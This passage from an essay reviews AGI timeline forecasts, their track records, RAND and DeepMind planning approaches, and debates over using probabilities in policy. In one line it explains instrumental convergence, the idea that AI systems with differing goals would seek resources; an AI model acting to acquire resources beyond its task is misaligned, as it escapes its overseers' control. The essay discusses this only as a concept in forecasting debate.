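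The 80 per cent is a forecast of what people will do, as is any claim that AGI will be built, even though it has no particular year attached. It also depends on whether the panellists agree that the result counts as AGI. It is therefore not an estimate of whether AGI is possible. Someone who is certain that AGI is possible could still give 30 per cent because she expects a permanent ban.

Someone who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving must be at least 80 per cent confident that it is possible, because whatever happens must be possible. But the remaining 20 per cent need not include any doubt that physics or computation allows it. To find out what experts think about possibility, a pollster would have to ask them directly, as Cybernews did when it offered "nobody can build it" as an answer.

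### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check the panel's long-range answers yet, but the deadlines for some short-range forecasts about AI have passed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting and arguing with one another. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the AI experts 8.6 per cent.

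If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in every 43 events to which she gives 2.3 per cent will occur, so one surprise does not prove her badly calibrated. But it does count against her relative to forecasters who gave the event a higher probability. The experts gave the actual outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and a person who had said 50 per cent would have given it almost 22 times as much.

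The same happened on three other questions, about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had put the chance that AI would do as well as it did by mid-2025 at between 7 and 20 per cent, and experts had put it at between 21 and 44 per cent. Both groups were too cautious on all four questions, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, were more cautious than the experts. But the four questions covered one technology over the same three years, so they are not independent tests. People who underestimate how fast language models will improve will get all four wrong.

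The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within months. Their skill did not carry over well to AI questions only three years ahead, so there is little reason to trust it for a date decades ahead. The experts did somewhat better, but knowing how AI works does not by itself make someone good at assigning probabilities. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise.

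Forecasters could underestimate AI's progress on tests and still expect human-level AI too early, because AI systems do much better on problems with definite answers, such as the Olympiad's, than on the untidy work that fills most jobs. The error is therefore not enough reason to move every AGI forecast earlier.

The 2026 panel shows how a forecaster's short-range and long-range answers can diverge. Forecasters estimated when an AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person eight hours, by METR's measure, and what task length AI would reach at that success rate by the end of 2026. The best result at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours.

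| Group | Longest task by end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

For the experts' first answer to be right, the horizon has to double about every seven months, which is METR's original trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight then takes 1.2 more doublings. If that takes until some time in 2030, each doubling lasts roughly 30 to 40 months. The median expert therefore seems to expect the trend to continue until December and then slow to about a quarter of its speed or less. Some experts may really expect a sharp slowdown, and the two medians need not come from the same person. But it seems more likely that people follow the trend for near dates and fall back on general caution for distant ones.

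Even the near forecast may have been too low when the panel made it. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart while the survey was still open. If the usual ratio between the two horizons held, the model's 80 per cent horizon was already about 2.7 to 4 hours.

An earlier round of the same panel shows how far experts differ. A quarter of them gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on one of the problems, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations. If mathematicians accept it as a full solution, the question will have been settled fourteen years early, and the experts who gave the higher probabilities will have the better score. But a high score on one question would not show which of the experts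 to believe about AGI.

### Why RAND trusts the direction more than the dates

Sarma and colleagues rate how robust the common signals about AI timelines are. They give specific dates a "low" rating, for reasons that apply to every forecast above. No AGI forecast has come due, so nobody can check whether the forecasters' probabilities are well calibrated. There are few independent models, each usually built by one team or even one person, and other researchers have not systematically reproduced them or checked the code for mistakes. Sarma and colleagues want more work like Titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model and Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts data. Weather forecasters, by comparison, find out the next day how accurate they were, and many competing teams have improved their methods over decades.

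Yet Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates "high", mainly because surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power all moved the same way. The shift also appears under different definitions. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Some forecasters pushed their dates back in late 2025, but those dates were still much earlier than the 2020 estimates. An error in one method could not easily explain all of this.

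The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. The independence is also doubtful. A Metaculus forecaster can read Cotra's report and the latest AI Impacts survey before entering a number, and the researchers in the survey have seen the same new AI models as everyone else. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. Agreement among three groups reacting to the same news is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

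Forecasts that can now be checked against events provide better support for the shift toward earlier dates. AI reached several milestones sooner than forecasters had expected in 2022, which gave them good reason to move their dates earlier but didn't show by how much. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

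A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives, so these forecasts might remain harder to judge than weather forecasts even after many more years of results. Investors who believe a forecast of 2030 may pay for the computers that make it come true, while governments that believe it may impose a pause that delays AGI. Something similar happened with Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers adopted it as a shared schedule because each company expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind.

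## Arguing and deciding about human-level AI without a known date

Governments, companies and researchers have to decide what to do about human-level AI before anyone can check a forecast of when it will arrive, and the forecast itself may change the date. Several common arguments make these decisions harder because their premises are about whether human-level AI is possible and their conclusions are about when it will arrive, or the reverse.

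### Four inferences that do not follow

In an interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists the 14 mistakes about timelines that he sees most often. One is to forecast what "could" happen instead of what "will". People who make this mistake conclude from "it can be built" that "it will be built soon".

A commenter on *Against AGI Timelines* comes close to this. Landau-Taylor complained that forecasters think the distance is short only because they cannot see the obstacles. The commenter replies that "the distance cannot be far because of instrumental convergence and AI criticality". Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources. The commenter presumably uses "criticality" to mean the point at which AI improves AI fast enough to keep the process going, like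 a chain reaction.

The commenter gives reasons and doesn't simply assume that what is possible is imminent, but those reasons bear on how fast AI would improve once the process had started. Szilard knew in 1933 that a chain reaction would multiply very quickly, but he couldn't tell from that how many years it would take to find the right element. Arguing for an early date requires evidence that today's systems are near the critical point. The commenter offers some, saying that GPT-4's training method was "easily capable of self improvement", but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and set off no such process.

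Other people treat an unknown date as a distant one. Someone pointed out to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that AI winters, periods when progress and funding dry up, had lasted as long as 30 years, and wrote that there was "no guarantee" the recent advance would not stall as well. Byrnes agreed, but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold". The remark about AI winters is true and does not by itself mean human-level AI is far away. It becomes a mistake when someone uses it as a reason not to prepare, because anyone who demands a guarantee first will prepare only for certainties. Nuclear physicists in 1939 assumed the bomb was far off and left it to the next generation, six years before the first test.

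A failed forecast can also lead people to conclude that what it predicted is impossible. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised", and in a televised debate that year he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. He relied heavily on the broken promises, but he also had a technical reason, which was that the number of possibilities a program must search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

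How much a failed date counts against possibility depends on how good the forecast was. Suppose that someone is 95 per cent sure that human-level AI is possible, and trusts a forecast that, if it is possible, it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2000. When 2000 passes without it, she should lower her confidence that it is possible:

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.79

If she had given arrival by 2000 a 10 per cent chance, her confidence would have fallen only from 95 to 94 per cent. A sceptic who thinks AI forecasts are worthless therefore can't also use their failure as strong evidence that human-level AI is impossible.

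The last mistake is to treat a claim as proven because nobody has ruled it out. The Global Risk Institute did this for quantum computers when it went from "no known fundamental barrier" to a question of "when" rather than "if". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from a similar observation. They "do not see any fundamental blockers" that would stop AI at the human level, so they treat more powerful AI as a serious possibility to prepare for. This reasoning is sound because a possibility can deserve preparation before anyone has proved it.

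People make the reverse mistake too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes AGI as "lacking clear definition or technical feasibility". But its introduction says only that AGI's feasibility is controversial, which does not show that AGI is infeasible.

### Should unsupported probabilities guide policy?

If knowing that something is possible is not enough to decide what to do, the next step is to ask for probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using probabilities that lack solid support. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not arrival dates, but parts of their argument apply to both.

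Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. For asteroids, researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them, with some physics, to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur. Extinction by AI has no reference class and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of it as guesses. The estimates also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

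A good track record on other questions would be weak evidence that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1 per cent. She would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet they calculate that telling her reliably from a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

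That problem concerns very rare events, such as one-in-a-million risks, so it matters less for forecasts that give human-level AI a 5 or a 40 per cent chance of arriving within some period. But these forecasts also lack a theory and a good reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates based on the brain's computing power, for example, rest on far weaker assumptions than the asteroid figures do.

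Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, since someone who has predicted several correctly has given others a reason to trust her next prediction, but they worry about what the milestones mean. On Metaculus, over 1,300 forecasters gave an aggregate probability of 96 per cent that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought a government would learn very little from a result on those exams.

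Their main reason for holding governments to a higher standard is political. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to release AI models openly, it owes the people who lose out a better explanation than that a forecaster's intuition was 10 per cent. Companies and private individuals may use such forecasts as they like.

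Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), defends assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. An engineer who thinks people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050 has to tell her space agency how unlikely, because the agency may act differently if the chance is 5 per cent than if it is 25 per cent. If she can't use a number, she has to find words that mean the same thing, and her listeners have to guess what probability she has in mind.

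Alexander argues that giving a percentage doesn't imply any particular level of knowledge, in reply to the complaint that it implies more than the speaker has. Someone can give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads because she knows it is fair, or because she knows it is biased but has no idea which way. The percentage describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask the speaker.

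That answer is right for someone who must decide now, but less helpful to someone who could wait. A few test throws of the biased coin would soon change the 50 per cent estimate, while another year of looking at the fair coin would not. A government choosing between acting on a forecast and paying for better evidence therefore needs to know which kind of 50 per cent it has. Alexander also points out that practised forecasters are often well calibrated, but the superforecasters' record suggests that this skill may not carry over to AI.

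A commenter on *Against AGI Timelines* denied that there is any default distribution over dates, and a simple calculation supports this. Alexander says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50 per cent. Someone who applied that rule to dates would give human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and also a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. Together these answers imply that it has no chance of arriving between 2030 and 2060, which a person who knows nothing has no basis for concluding. Ignorance does not yield a neutral set of dates, so the claim that human-level AI is a long way off needs evidence as much as the claim that it is coming soon.

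Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can have a probability. The remaining dispute is over who has to justify their numbers. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom; Betz raises a similar question about who must prove a possibility. Their rule is defensible for governments in a democracy, but it does not make the risk any smaller, and a government that follows it should know that it is assigning the burden of proof without establishing how large the risk is.

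### Why bare possibility is too cheap

Dropping probabilities and preparing for whatever is possible would not avoid the dispute, because countless things are possible and a list of them gives no order of priority. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, though nobody can rule one out. Money and attention spent on one remote possibility are unavailable for the others and for present problems such as disease.

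A stricter standard of possibility shortens the list of risks to consider. Shah and colleagues prioritise risks for which they can foresee how AI might acquire the necessary capabilities, and leave more speculative ones to later research. Katzav similarly requires that a possibility be consistent with what people know about the mechanisms involved. Human-level AI meets this standard far more easily than an alien invasion does, since companies are spending heavily to build it and their systems improve measurably from year to year.

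Ranking human-level AI against a pandemic or a war takes more than passing the test. It also requires some idea of how likely and how bad each would be, though a very rough idea is sometimes enough.

### When a disputed probability is good enough

Suppose that a measure costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of *L* if human-level AI arrives within some period. If *p* is the chance that it arrives, the measure is worth its cost on average when

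*p* × *L* > 1

The break-even chance is therefore 1/*L*. One forecaster might give a 5 per cent chance of arrival in the period, and another 40 per cent.

| Loss averted | Break-even chance | Average benefit at 5% | Average benefit at 40% | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 2.5 | 20 | Yes, both would pay |
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 2 | No, only one would pay |

When the loss is 50, they don't need to agree on the date, because both of their figures are well above 2 per cent. When it is 5, their disagreement matters, and better evidence about dates would be worth getting. Mosca's test for encryption is similar, because the hospital and the shop needed very different degrees of precision about when the same machine would arrive.

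The example assumes that the measure always works. If it works half the time, the break-even chances double to 4 and 40 per cent. The forecasters still agree about the large loss, though the more cautious one has much less room for error. A measure may also bring benefits that do not depend on AI. If these are worth 0.8 units, avoiding the loss has to justify only the remaining 0.2 units of the cost. The break-even chance for the smaller loss then falls from 20 to 4 per cent, and both forecasters would pay for the measure.

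The same arithmetic applies to a government that declines to state a probability. If it accepts the cost of 1 and the loss of 50 but still rejects the measure, it is acting as if the chance were below 2 per cent. It may instead dispute the cost or the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection when they argue that restricting AI development could increase the danger, which would make the measure's benefit negative at any probability.

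The same arithmetic can be misused to make almost any expense seem justified. If the potential loss is a million times the expense, the break-even chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can defend every additional safety measure by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

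The remedy is to use the test only where there is enough evidence to judge whether the probability is likely to be above or below the threshold. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of human-level AI within some period from a one-in-a-billion chance. But most published surveys and models put the chance within twenty years far above 2 per cent, and anyone who puts it below that has to explain why those estimates are too high.

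### RAND's measures for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues build their advice on a similar distinction. Some measures are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a method unlike today's. They include hiring government staff who understand the technology, being able to test AI systems independently, tracking what they can do, and maintaining forums where countries can coordinate. In the terms of the example, these measures have large benefits that don't depend on the date, so their break-even chance is very low.

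Other measures are timeline-contingent, which means they make sense only if AI arrives early, such as strict safety requirements in the near term, or only if it arrives late, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers. Sarma and colleagues do not rule out either kind, but ask governments to state which timeline they are assuming and set times to reconsider it.

They also suggest letting events decide when to act:

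| Area | What should prompt action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Nothing; support continues throughout | These take years, and stopping and starting wastes money |
| Jobs and education | Observed effects on employment, wages and productivity | People can measure these |

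Governments have to prepare the measures in the last row before they see the effects that would trigger them, because better unemployment insurance or retraining takes years to set up. Retraining might also be useless if AI displaced many kinds of worker at once, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

The RAND review says planners should revise a belief in long timelines if, for example, AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or more than half of AI research is automated. Elsewhere it cautions against letting such thresholds trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted tests designed to last for years, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. The two passages are compatible if reaching a threshold only obliges officials to think again. But officials can think again without doing anything,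 so a government that fears its own inertia may want to commit to more.

Continuous support for AI development is also less neutral than the other items on the list. The review treats American leadership in AI as valuable on any timeline, but Ord favours a ban on building superintelligence and thinks that a country about to gain a decisive lead could provoke a pre-emptive attack. If faster progress is dangerous, money that speeds it up is not safe on every timeline. Independent testing of AI systems has little or none of this problem.

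An agency's budget choices also depend on how soon it thinks human-level AI may arrive. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of their preparations will not be ready in time. An agency that can't afford everything must decide whether to begin with what it can finish in a year or with what takes ten.

### DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that it will be developed by 2030. They mean a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want their safety measures to be "anytime", meaning that developers could put them in place quickly if they had to. Most of the measures, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what it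 does, fit into the way companies already train AI.

They prefer more improvised methods, with what they call rough edges, because some approaches that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. A company that knew it had until 2060 could reasonably put more of its effort into those guarantees. The approach therefore depends on the judgment that 2030 is plausible, though it doesn't require a central estimate of the date.

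They also assume that AI will not jump suddenly in general ability as long as the computing power and research effort behind it grow gradually. If that is right, developers can test each safety method on slightly more capable systems and find its faults before the stakes become extreme, however many months or years the steps take. They do not assume that the steps will be slow, because AI that automates research could speed up progress. A sudden jump in ability would undermine the plan more than the early arrival of human-level AI would.

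This approach is sensible for one developer, but it would be a bad one for everyone to adopt. Ord recommends a portfolio, in which different people prepare for different dates. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from about three years to more than a hundred. With a range that wide, a project that takes five years can still be the better choice. If a project would do ten times as much good as a quick one, but there is a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives before it produces results, it is still five times as valuable on average. Treaties, new research fields and careers in government all take years to build, and they would suffer if everyone planned only for AI arriving in 2030.

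### How money and pauses move the date

Planners may help set the date of human-level AI, though all these plans treat it as outside their control. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of AGI attract investment partly because nobody can check them. The paper calls this "deep hype", exaggeration about a future so distant and vague that the promise never has to be met. A firm that promises to transform civilisation can change what it means by AGI and keep raising money, whereas a firm that promises a new kind of insulin will eventually either have it or not.

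The paper is theoretical and based on selected statements by people in the industry. It doesn't measure how much money such promises have brought in, and it can't show that they are false. But its point about checking is a good reason not to drop dates from the debate entirely. Someone who says "AGI is coming" can attract investors for decades without being proved wrong, whereas someone who says "AGI by 2030" will be proved wrong if it hasn't arrived by then.

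Pessimism can slow a field down in the same way. The British government cut its support for AI research after Lighthill's report. If progress in Britain was then disappointing, his report was partly the cause, so the disappointment is only weak evidence that he was right.

Developers and governments can also choose to slow the work, and no one can predict from a trend line whether they will. A pause of a few weeks would matter little when forecasts differ by decades.

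A longer halt could matter far more. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He concedes that a moratorium might backfire. If chip makers kept producing during a three-year ban and the available computing power doubled every year, developers would restart with eight times as much and could make up some of the lost time. He also thinks a ban might last, as people got used to it and investors lost interest. He argues that researchers have largely refrained from cloning humans mainly because they think it would be wrong, not because inspectors watch every laboratory.

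Since the date depends on choices about policy and investment, a single probability can mislead the people who make those choices. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor explains the problem with an asteroid. If astronomers were certain that engineers would deflect it, they would put the chance of an impact close to zero, but engineers would still need to deflect it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want conditional forecasts, which estimate how the timeline would change under different policies or levels of investment.

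Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2035 if governments leave developers alone and 10 per cent if they agree on a moratorium. If she puts the chance of a moratorium at 30 per cent, her overall figure is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 per cent. A minister who hears only the overall figure can't tell that she expects a moratorium to cut the chance from 50 per cent to 10.
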